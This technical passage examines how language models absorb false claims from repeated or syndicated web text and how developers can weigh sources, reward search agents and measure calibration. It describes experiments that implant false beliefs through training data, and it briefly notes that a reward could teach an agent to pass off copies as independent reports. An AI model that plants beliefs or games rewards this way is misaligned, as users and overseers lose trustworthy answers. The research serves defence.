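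Coherence doesn't explain every result. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, lost to the truth, and Krestnikov can't explain why. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the predictability of the errors made a clear difference. The correct share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to about 43% to 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, although the correct solution still beat that error.

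Frequency matters even more for coherent errors. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. (With only one possible false answer, the pairwise test is sound.)

A press release that many sites copy word for word has the same effect as a coherent error. Suppose a firm claims that its laptop battery lasts 20 hours, and an independent test finds 12. If four sites copy the release and one reports the test, 80% of the training text supports the false figure. Going by Krestnikov's results, the model would probably learn the 20-hour figure.

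Four sites making unrelated mistakes would mislead the model less. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct one kept a 36% share, above the 20% that frequency alone would give. Grouping copies and counting each group once would reduce the battery example to one claim against one. The model would then have no clear preference, so it would need a source label or other evidence to favour the test.

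Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and battery tests differ from multiplication problems. But a similar experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs also found no preference for the true version over one in which names were replaced consistently (every "France" became "Japan").

### Why a factual quiz is not enough

The obvious test is to ask the model about each claim and count the answers, but Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that this can miss a lot. They trained eight models, with 500 million to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false capital appeared in 1,000 statements, and they trained control models on the same number of true statements.

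On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The same models then played a guessing game with eight city cards. A fixed procedure put seven yes/no questions to the model, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used its answers to pick a card. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models.

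Some of that difference comes from the game's design, since the rule can correct one wrong answer. Conversely, the quiz missed some damage that appeared in the game. With 500 statements per capital, the smallest model still favoured the true capital on the quiz in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training had switched the pick from the true card to the false one.

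Correcting the facts did not always correct the model's decisions. In one set of runs, false statements had replaced the true ones, and the researchers then trained the model on the true capitals. It preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but ended only 10.8% of its games on the right card, slightly worse than chance. Control models given the same extra training reached 88.4%. Where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

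The researchers also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales, but 183 was actually the number of people who had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Arson arrests came up in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a quiz about the number would have missed more than half of them.

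In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Texts that paired the correct number, 24, with "arrests for arson" still led to false claims about arrests in 58% of answers. A test for portal items should therefore check who did what to whom, as well as names and figures.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer a wider set of questions in *Believe It or Not*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 machine-written documents about a single false fact, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

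Most of the false beliefs affected these tasks and survived the argument. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were weaker. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

These beliefs carried over to other tasks much better than the false capitals did. One likely reason is that their training text was more varied. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases, while Tian and Rizoiu built their false statements from templates. If variety is the reason, filler that tells a false story as news, advice and commentary may do more harm than one sentence repeated a thousand times.

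A metadata tag could limit that harm if the model learns to believe the claim only when the tag is present. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that each followed a metadata tag. They tried three learning rates, which set how much each update changes the weights. With the tag, the model accepted the false fact about equally often at all three rates. Without it, the model's belief stayed at its untrained level at the lowest rate, but the model still accepted the fact at the two higher rates.

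That tag stated the fact itself rather than naming a source, so the result doesn't show that "Origin: findplace.xyz" would confine a claim in the same way. The result is still a reason for developers to ask their test questions without labels, and to repeat them whenever they change the learning rate. Sutradhar and Roger also put true facts in some of the tags, because otherwise the model could have learned that the tag meant "false".

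### How a model might learn to track truth

Pretraining text isn't labeled as true or false, so researchers have tried to explain how a model could learn the difference. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that the model groups writers who share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, into "personas". Given some text, the model infers which persona probably wrote it and continues it as that persona would.

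To test this, they fine-tuned the model Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA. On the remaining, unrelated questions, the share of its answers that were truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Training on untruthful answers cut the automatic score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. The model therefore seems to have switched persona, although part of the gain may come from a habit of answering "no", since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. Using only the question, they could also predict somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful.

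They then trained small models on arithmetic from artificial writers, some of whom used the wrong meaning for symbols. When some writers were right about nearly everything, the model predicted that a generally truthful writer would be right about a symbol it had never seen that writer use. When each writer was right about different symbols, the model did not generalize this way. It predicted that even the writer with the best record would get such a symbol wrong, because the most similar other writer did. A portal's host label resembles this second setup, since it covers items that are right about some things and wrong about others.

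Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give an account that doesn't depend on style. They suggest that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model can predict text better if it detects a false statement and assigns a higher probability to the next one being false too.

Small models trained on sequences of two facts memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. In 99% of the sequences both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random. A weighted sum of the models' internal numbers began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, a false first fact began to lower the models' confidence in the usual answer for the second.

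If a fraction *ρ* of the sequences is true and there are very many possible answers, the most that a model can gain from tracking truth is, in bits per prediction:

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The fully trained models never learned the separation when every sequence was true, which is another reason to keep a small amount of known filler in the training data.

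The evidence from real text is weaker. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two false events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so "The merger did not go ahead" would count as a false event even in an accurate article. The result therefore provides little evidence about false reporting.

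In Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations towards their average for true statements made the correct ending more likely again. This shows that false sentences in the prompt affect the model's predictions, but not that the model learns less from false text during training.

There are fewer cues for both mechanisms on an aggregator page. Filler written in good news style can look like the work of a truthful persona. If a developer stores the whole page as one document, a Reuters report may sit next to an invented story, which weakens the link between the truth of neighbouring statements. Splitting the page into items restores that link, but a short item like the Bridgeton story may contain no other falsehood to show that it is unreliable.

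### A swapped-origin test for aggregator data

A developer can combine these experiments' methods to test host and origin labels separately. They should run the test on copies of the model that no user will use, since it involves training on false claims.

The test needs facts that the model cannot already know. The developer might write 2,000 claims about fictional people, firms and towns, word each one several ways, and pair it with an equally plausible alternative. For a claim that a factory opened in May, the alternative might be that it opened in June. The developer can then ask an untrained copy of the model to choose between the two, to measure how often the model would pick the claim by guessing.

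In the first stage, the model reads older items labelled with their host and origin, plus unlabelled text that confirms or contradicts them. To match the invented portal, that text would confirm 95% of a fictional agency's claims and 50% of a fictional content farm's. In the second stage, the model reads the 2,000 new claims, which no other text confirms or contradicts.

The origins are then swapped between two copies of the model. In the first copy, half of the new claims carry the agency's label and half carry the farm's. In the second copy, each claim carries the other label. The wording and the host stay the same, so neither style nor subject can explain a difference. The result is the average over all the claims:

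gap = share internalised under the agency's label − share internalised under the farm's label

With 2,000 claims, the sampling error is at most about 1.6 points, so a gap above 3 points would rarely arise by chance. The developer should still repeat the whole test with different random starting points, because chance variation in a single training run can affect all the claims together.

To separate origin from host, half of the new claims should appear on portals from the first stage and half on hosts that the model has never seen. These invented figures show the share of claims internalised under three possible outcomes:

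| New claim | Model learned origins | Model learned only hosts | Model learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, familiar portal | 70% | 62% | 55% |
| Content farm, familiar portal | 45% | 62% | 55% |
| Agency, new host | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Content farm, new host | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Only a model that has learned to use origins will believe the agency's claims more than the farm's, and the difference should be about the same on both kinds of host. Some of the new claims should also be labeled with an origin that never appeared in the first stage. If the model believes those claims more than the agency's, as the unseen-tag puzzle suggests it might, the developer should not rely on labels to protect the model from new content farms.

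A further batch can test repetition. The model reads an agency report that contradicts the farm's claim, first alongside ten identical copies of the claim and then alongside only one. Comparing the two results shows whether the agency's label outweighs the extra copies.

The final questions should be short and unlabeled. Some should ask for the claim directly, and others should set a task that depends on it, such as planning deliveries around the factory's opening date. If the model favors the agency's claim in its direct answers but not in its delivery plans, the training has not yet changed the decisions users care about.

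## Training the model to weigh conflicting sources while it reads

A model that retrieves several documents can compare them before it answers. When they disagree, it has to choose one claim, report both, or say that it can't tell which is right. Developers can train the model to handle these conflicts better, or change how it processes the documents.

### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied source preference, a model's tendency to choose a claim because of the source named beside it. They tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair covered the same fictional person, company or building and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each model received the two descriptions as tables and had to pick answer A or B. Because the subjects were fictional,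 the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies, newspapers, people with ordinary names, and social-media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers ran each pair with and without sources and took the difference:

preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 48% when neither table has a source, and 70% when a government agency supports A and a social-media user supports B. The model's preference for the agency is then 22 percentage points. Models may also favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

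Of the 13 models, 11 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals. All the models favoured a claim with any source over one with none, and tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although it was the right answer whenever the tables had no sources.

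The order reversed when the weaker source's claim appeared twice. The researchers put a government agency against social-media users and measured how far the repeated claim moved the average preference:

| How the prompt showed the users' claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30 points |
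| One table naming two users | 6 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social-media claim. In the third, the models stayed with the government's claim, although two users still supported the social-media one. The models were therefore reacting mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of witnesses. A portal's syndicated copies are the kind of text that would trigger this repetition bias.

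The researchers prompted the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence their choice. This moved the answers back towards the government, but usually not far enough to restore the original order.

The models answered without reasoning first and read tables instead of articles. Newer models that reason before answering may do better.

### When the publisher's name outweighs the article

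A publisher's name might matter less when a model compares real news articles, which differ in much more than one detail. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article of each kind, chose one and explained its choice.

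The researchers hid the publishers' names in one condition and showed them in another. They also swapped the names, for example by putting a left-leaning outlet's name on the right-leaning article and vice versa. In a further condition, they kept the real names but told the model not to favour any news source.

Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping the names changed them again. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they kept choosing those names even when the text came from a right-leaning outlet, so the name affected their choices more than the content did. Smaller models had weaker preferences. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect, and sometimes it made them choose left-leaning and centrist outlets even more often.

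The swaps show that a model can become more or less likely to recommend an article when it is labelled with the name of an outlet that had nothing to do with it. A portal creates the same mismatch when it credits the wrong origin. However, recommending an article isn't the same as believing its claims, and AllSides sorts outlets by politics rather than accuracy. Some preference for an outlet with a good record would also be reasonable.

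The preferences depended partly on the subject, as a sensible reader's would. In a separate test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

Khan and colleagues also found that models connect different versions of a publisher's name only when the versions look alike. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its account name, @apfactcheck. If a model judges names by their appearance, a content farm could gain trust by choosing a name or web address that closely resembles a known publisher's. The researchers warn about such imitation but did not test it with fake brands. Labels that mark an origin as confirmed would also help models detect it.

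### Six copies against one newspaper

Suppose a user asks whether a new phone is waterproof. Six portals carry the manufacturer's press release, which says it is. The press office is right 60% of the time. One newspaper, which is right 90% of the time, tested the phone independently and says it isn't.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". With no other evidence, the odds are 1. On a yes/no question, a source that is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds of its answer by *r*/(1 − *r*). This factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the press office and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the newspaper.

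If a model counts the portals as six independent witnesses, the odds that the phone is waterproof are:

1.5⁶ / 9 = 11.39 / 9 = 1.27

If the model counts each portal separately, the probability is 0.56, so it favors the press release's version. If it counts the release once, the odds are 1.5/9 = 0.17 and the probability is 0.14, so it gives the opposite answer from the same evidence. With ten portals counted separately, the probability would be 0.86.

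Mistakes like this seem to be common in at least one real product. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. They found that 33% cited several web addresses that led back to a single original source.

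The odds calculation applies only when the sources contradict each other on a question with one correct answer, and many apparent conflicts aren't like that. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had experts read the search results for 458 questions and classify the disagreements:

| What the results contained | Questions | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
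| Different answers that can all be true | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe both sides |
| Outdated information | 62 | Use the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these aren't natural frequencies. Search engines also rank poor sites lower, so a portal might show more false items than search results do. Still, a model trained only to find the more reliable source would handle many of these questions badly. For example, two newspapers can give different numbers of countries that recognise same-sex marriage because one article is a year older. Prompting models to identify the type of conflict first improved their answers considerably.

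### Teaching the model to use reliability labels

The most direct remedy is to label each document's reliability and train the model to use the labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*.

The researchers started with questions with known answers and a set of documents for each. Their software labelled each document or sentence as high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that took both the content and the labels into account. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models to write these explanations without seeing the answer, using the standard loss for next-word prediction.

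During training, "credibility" meant only how well a document matched the question. The researchers then tested whether the models could use labels that also reflected the source's reliability. For 480 multiple-choice news questions, they mixed real articles with fake ones that GPT-3.5 and another model had written to support a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when three quarters of the articles were fake.

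| Base model | No labels | Labels, no special training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 18 | 21 | 44 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 20 | 23 | 48 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20 | 32 | 61 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models without labels did worse than chance. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the improvement in the last column. Pan and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model on the same questions without labels. When they gave it labels in the test, it scored about 40%, close to the 44% scored by the model trained with labels. When half of the articles were fake, the two models scored about the same, at 48% and 47%.

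Credibility-aware generation needs reliability labels from an outside source, because the model learns to use them but not to produce them. Replacing the software's labels with perfect ones raised the smaller Llama model's score by an average of 14 points on three other question sets.

In the news test, each label also combined relevance, date and reliability. The software lowered a document's relevance rating if the document was old, then used the lower of that rating and the source's reliability rating as the label. A "low" label could therefore mean that a document was off-topic, outdated or unreliable. When the researchers deleted every document with a low label, the ordinary Mistral model still scored only 22%, perhaps because some of the true articles were deleted too. A portal developer should keep relevance, date and reliability in separate fields.

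The method gives some protection against large numbers of fake articles. As the share of fakes rose from a half to three quarters, the trained Mistral model's score fell from 68% to 61%, while the ordinary model's score, with the same labels, fell from 52% to 32%. However, the fakes had the lowest possible source rating. Six copies of a press release might all carry a "medium" label, and this training doesn't teach the model that they are one source.

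### Reducing attention to weak items

Without retraining the model, a developer can also change how much it attends to each document. As a language model produces a word, components called attention heads each divide a total weight of 1 among the words that came before. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the share that goes to words in less credible documents.

The researchers first find the attention heads through which a fake document most affects the model's answer. For each of 100 questions, they give the model several true documents and one fake, and record the probability of the wrong answer that the fake supports. They then make one head at a time ignore the fake and measure how far that probability falls. They adjust the heads with the largest average falls.

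For a new question, they rescale each document's credibility score *s*:

factor = (*s* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In each chosen head, the method multiplies the attention on every word by the factor for its document, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. The question and instructions have a factor of 1. The table shows the percentage of trivia questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly.

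| Documents and method | With perfect scores | With scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four true documents | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| The same four and one fake, scores not used | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Scores written in the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Documents with low scores deleted | Not tested | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 64.4 | 62.2 |

With perfect scores, CrAM's attention reweighting did far better here than its competitor but almost no better than deleting the fake document, since the four true documents alone scored 64.3. Reweighting was more useful with imperfect scores, beating deletion by 4.5 points for this model and by about 2 to 3 points for two others. On a second set of questions, CrAM with perfect scores did better than the true documents alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that some fakes revealed the right answer by denying it.

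CrAM needs outside scores and access to the model's internal workings, which rules out most commercial chatbots. Its rescaling also discards a lot of information. If two news agencies score 0.95 and 0.94, their factors are 1 and 0, so the adjusted heads ignore the second agency.

Copies of a press release can still get more attention together than a higher-scoring newspaper article. Suppose the release scores 0.6, the newspaper scores 0.9, and the search also returns a filler item that scores 0.5. Each copy of the release then has a factor of 0.25 and the newspaper has a factor of 1, so if every item started with equal attention, the six copies together would get 1.5 times as much as the newspaper. Without the filler, the copies would score lowest and get no attention. The software should therefore merge copies first and use a fixed scale.

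### Estimating reliability from agreement

Some methods estimate reliability from how often sources agree, so they need no outside scores. The software collects each source's answers to many questions and treats the majority answer as provisionally correct. It scores each source by how often it matched the majority, gives higher-scoring sources more weight in the vote, and repeats these steps until the scores settle. For a new question, it retrieves relevant documents from the best sources and takes a weighted vote.

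*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to single documents. It assumes that credible documents tend to be close in meaning to other credible documents, and scores each document by that closeness.

Agreement is good evidence when sources make their mistakes separately, but copies ruin it. Suppose the six portals always repeat the press office, and the software compares them with the newspaper on 100 yes/no questions. The portals are the majority every time, so the software rates each of them 100% reliable. The newspaper agrees with the press office when both are right or both are wrong:

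0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

The newspaper's score is therefore 58%, though it is actually right 90% of the time and the portals 60%. More questions wouldn't help, because the portals would agree on those too.

Merging the copies leaves two sources that agree 58% of the time, which doesn't reveal which of them is better. A third independent source makes it possible to tell. For two sources with reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ and an agreement rate *a*:

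2*a* − 1 = (2*r*₁ − 1)(2*r*₂ − 1)

Suppose the third source is right 80% of the time. It agrees with the newspaper on 74% of questions and with the press office on 56%. For the three pairs, 2*a* − 1 is then 0.16, 0.48 and 0.12. The newspaper's reliability *r* follows from:

(2*r* − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 0.64

This gives *r* = 90%, as long as the sources are right more often than wrong. The software has found the correct figure without checking any facts. It would fail again if the third source took its facts from the press release, even in new wording, so checking for copied text isn't enough.

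### Training the model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove repetition bias by training a model to answer as if each claim had appeared only once. They made two copies of Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. One, the teacher, stayed unchanged. They trained the other, the student, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one prompt repeated a table. The loss was:

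loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's existing source preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a claim appears twice. The researchers then trained the student for 200 more steps on the first term alone, to preserve more of the original preferences.

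Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while testing used government agencies and social-media users. The test prompt also told the model to consider credibility, so the results show the combined effect of training and prompting. When a government agency's claim conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the conflicting claim came from a social-media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

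This method needs no reliability scores, and it addresses the problem of copies directly. But the student model inherits the teacher's preferences, including any preference for a famous but careless outlet.

The training may also teach the model to ignore real confirmation. Suppose two independent reporters, each right 80% of the time, contradict a newspaper that is right 90% of the time. The odds that the reporters are right are 4 × 4 / 9 = 1.78, so they are probably right. A model that counted their claim only once would use odds of 4/9 and favor the newspaper's claim. After training, Gemma also gave more similar answers whether two users' matching claims appeared in one table or two. But the ordinary models barely counted the second user when both claims were in one table, so this similarity doesn't show that Gemma had learned to count independent witnesses.

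Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved their artificial task, and that they don't know whether the training works on realistic documents. On portals, the training would be most useful for the reworded copies that matching software misses, so the training data should include them.

### Rewarding search agents for using sources well

Developers often train search agents, models that run their own web searches, with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the reward checks only the final answer, an agent can cite six copies of a press release and still get the full reward whenever the release happens to be right.

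*Chaining the Evidence* is one of several recent attempts to reward the reasoning as well. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives credit for thorough reasoning that rests on cited facts and links them together. That discourages invented evidence, but a citation can support a claim perfectly and still lead to filler. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), which trains a small model to pass questions to suitable agents, puts source credibility directly into the reward. Part of the reward is:

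content quality = *α* × relevance + (1 − *α*) × trust

Another language model supplies both scores, so its source preferences affect the training. An agent could learn to favour well-known names simply because the scoring model does.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to the six-portal problem. Their reward model puts each answer through a series of checks and stops at the first failure. The number of the failed check becomes the score:

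| Score | Check that the answer fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim cites a relevant document |
| 2 | At least two cited documents support it |
| 3 | These documents have at least two independent origins |
| 4 | The answer recognises any conflict between sources |
| 5 | It describes the agreement or disagreement accurately |
| 6 | It weighs authority, date and consistency to settle the conflict |
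| 7 | None |

A reward model with 4 billion parameters gave the correct score for 83.9% of 1,160 test answers. The researchers then used it to train a Qwen3-8B agent on search results fixed in advance, so the agent could improve only by using the documents better. Training raised the agent's average score on 512 cases from 2.83 to 4.19, as graded by a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of answers that scored at least 5 rose from 19% to 40%.

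No part of the reward measured whether the answers were true. Zhao and colleagues intend it to complement a check of the final answer, and the waterproof phone example shows why it shouldn't be used alone. Taken literally, the rules give a score of 2 to an answer that cites only the newspaper, because it has one supporting document, and a 3 to an answer that cites two copies of the press release. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better-sourced answer gets 0.17 and the worse one 0.33. A reward for portals should score one strong source above any number of copies.

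The same reward could teach an agent to disguise copies as independent reports. If all the evidence comes from one origin, no honest answer can score above 3, but a misleading one might if the reward model doesn't detect the deception. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate out these cases in their evaluation. Developers should also read some of the high-scoring answers themselves.

### What a reliability label should change

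Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, argue that reliability labels can have too much influence. They gave models 1,584 claims with evidence and labelled each rated source as high or low trust. The models had to say whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, how confident they were, and whether they needed to search further. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels and left everything else unchanged.

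In their view, a label should affect the model's confidence and its decision to search, but not its verdict. Confidence and searching changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the swap also changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward raised the rate of changed verdicts for the 8-billion-parameter model from 10.5% to 15.0% on the main test.

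Most of these changes were to or from "insufficient evidence", which can be reasonable when the only support comes from a weak source. Reversals between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to defend when every label moves in the same direction. Reinforcement learning reduced these reversals from 4.2% to 2.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the training may have improved calibrated trust more than the headline figure suggests.

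When sources contradict each other, the labels should sometimes change the verdict. If the press office were 90% reliable and the newspaper 60%, the phone would probably be waterproof. Su and colleagues try to reduce verdict changes by training the model on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, with the same correct verdict both times. This reduced verdict changes in four of six settings for a 4-billion-parameter model but had no detectable effect at 8 billion. A portal developer could use the method when all the evidence points the same way, but using it on conflicting sources might teach the model to ignore reliability where it matters most.

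### Practice cases for portals

The odds calculation can supply better training targets. For each practice question, the developer's software would assemble several items, record the origin and copy group of each, and calculate the probability that a well-informed reader should give to each answer. The loss would then be:

loss = *D*(calculated probability, model's probability)

For the phone, the target is 14% "yes", whether the prompt contains one, three or six copies of the release. This resembles the training that reduced repetition bias, but the target comes from measured reliability instead of another model's preferences. The method needs outside reliability scores, and the model would learn any errors in those scores or in the copy groups.

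The set should also include cases where the number of sources that agree matters. If three independent papers, each right 80% of the time, contradict one that is right 90% of the time, the model's target probability for the three papers' claim is 88%. Without such cases, the model could do well by ignoring how many sources agree. Other cases should have imitated names whose origin is unknown, outdated figures, or disagreements that have no single answer.

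A good share of the cases should include fictional sources whose reliability figures don't follow the usual ranking of government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Otherwise the model could score well by relying on famous names and never learn to read the records.

### When the outsider is right

One objection is that a model trained to trust established institutions will dismiss an outsider who is correct. Suppose an agency that is right 95% of the time says a town's water is safe, and a resident whose claims are right 60% of the time says it isn't. The odds that the resident is right are 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%. That estimate is correct given those figures, but a model that sides with the agency would still reject a true warning in about one such case in fourteen.

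Schuster and colleagues reply that they describe models' preferences and don't prescribe them. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but say that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Institutions can come under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate, and they tend to reproduce inequalities of race and gender. On those subjects, marginalised people may be more credible than the official account that drowns them out. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether models' preferences are desirable, and ask for ways to let users see and adjust them.

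Measuring reliability by subject would help, because an agency may be right about almost everything except its own failures. If it is right only 70% of the time when it denies a fault of its own, the probability that the resident is right rises from 7% to 39%. If three independent residents made the same claim, it would be 59%.

Even against the agency's full 95%, reports from eight independent residents would bring the probability that their claim is true to 57%. If the eight accounts were all reposting one resident's message, the probability would be 7%. A model that can't tell these cases apart will either accept copied claims or ignore people who independently saw the same thing.

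## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

A model that weighs its sources well can still be too confident in its answer. In the waterproof phone example, the evidence gives the newspaper's "no" an 86% probability of being correct. A model that answers "no" with 99% confidence has chosen the more likely answer but will still mislead anyone who relies on that number. Counting correct answers doesn't reveal this overconfidence. The developer has to record the model's confidence in many claims, establish which claims are true, and compare the stated confidence with the share that are true.

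### Three measures, applied to the portal

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A single claim is either true or false and has no accuracy rate of its own, so researchers sort claims into bands by confidence, usually ten, and compare the averages within each band:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of claims and *n*ₘ is the number in band *m*. If the claims in one band have an average confidence of 85% and 70% of them are true, that band has a gap of 15 points.

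The Brier score needs no bands. It compares the confidence *c* in each claim with the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

For the third measure, the developer calculates the calibration error separately for each origin type *o*, then takes the weighted average:

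calibration error by origin = Σ (*N*ₒ / *N*) × calibration errorₒ

Suppose two models judge claims on the invented portal, which is 60% reporting, 25% promotion and 15% filler. One gives every claim 82% confidence, while the other gives 95% to reporting, 70% to promotion and 50% to filler.

The first model gives every claim 82% confidence, and 82% of the claims are true, so its pooled calibration error is zero. In its Brier score, each of the 820 true claims adds 0.18² = 0.0324 and each of the 180 false ones adds 0.82² = 0.6724. The total is 147.6, or 0.148 per claim. The second model's total is 118.5, or 0.119 per claim, with 28.5 from reporting, 52.5 from promotion and 37.5 from filler.

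| Measure | 82% for everything | Trust by item type |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.148 | 0.119 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Calibration error, reporting | 0.13 | 0 |
| Calibration error, promotion | 0.12 | 0 |
| Calibration error, filler | 0.32 | 0 |
| Calibration error by origin | 0.156 | 0 |

(AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half.)

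The pooled calibration error is zero for both models, so it hides the failure that source training is meant to fix. The Brier score does distinguish them, but it also depends on how hard the claims are, so scores are comparable only on the same set of claims. If the portal cuts reporting to 35% and filler grows to 40%, the second model's trust is still exactly right, yet its Brier score rises to 0.169, which is worse than the flat model's score on the old mixture.

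The weighted average can also hide a large error on one origin. A model that trusts reporting and promotion the right amount but trusts filler 32 points too much scores only 0.048, so the developer should report the figure for each origin as well. Errors can cancel within an origin too. If a press office is right about 95% of launch dates and 45% of performance claims, in equal numbers, a flat 70% confidence matches its average accuracy but is off by 25 points on every claim.

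Splitting the claims more finely would catch this, but small groups are noisy. In a group of 50 claims, about half of them true, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of nearly 6 points by chance, compared with just over 1 point in a group of 1,000 such claims.

### Reading confidence from a model

All three formulas need a number for the model's confidence, and there are several ways to get one.

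A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a yes/no question, the developer can calculate the model's confidence in "yes" by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Longer answers are harder because the probability is split among different wordings. A model might give 45% to "May", 30% to "In May" and 15% to "It opened in May". Its confidence that the answer is May is 90%, but the most likely wording has only 45%. In a model that reasons before answering, the final token's probability is often close to 100% simply because the answer already appears in the reasoning. Many commercial providers don't release these probabilities.

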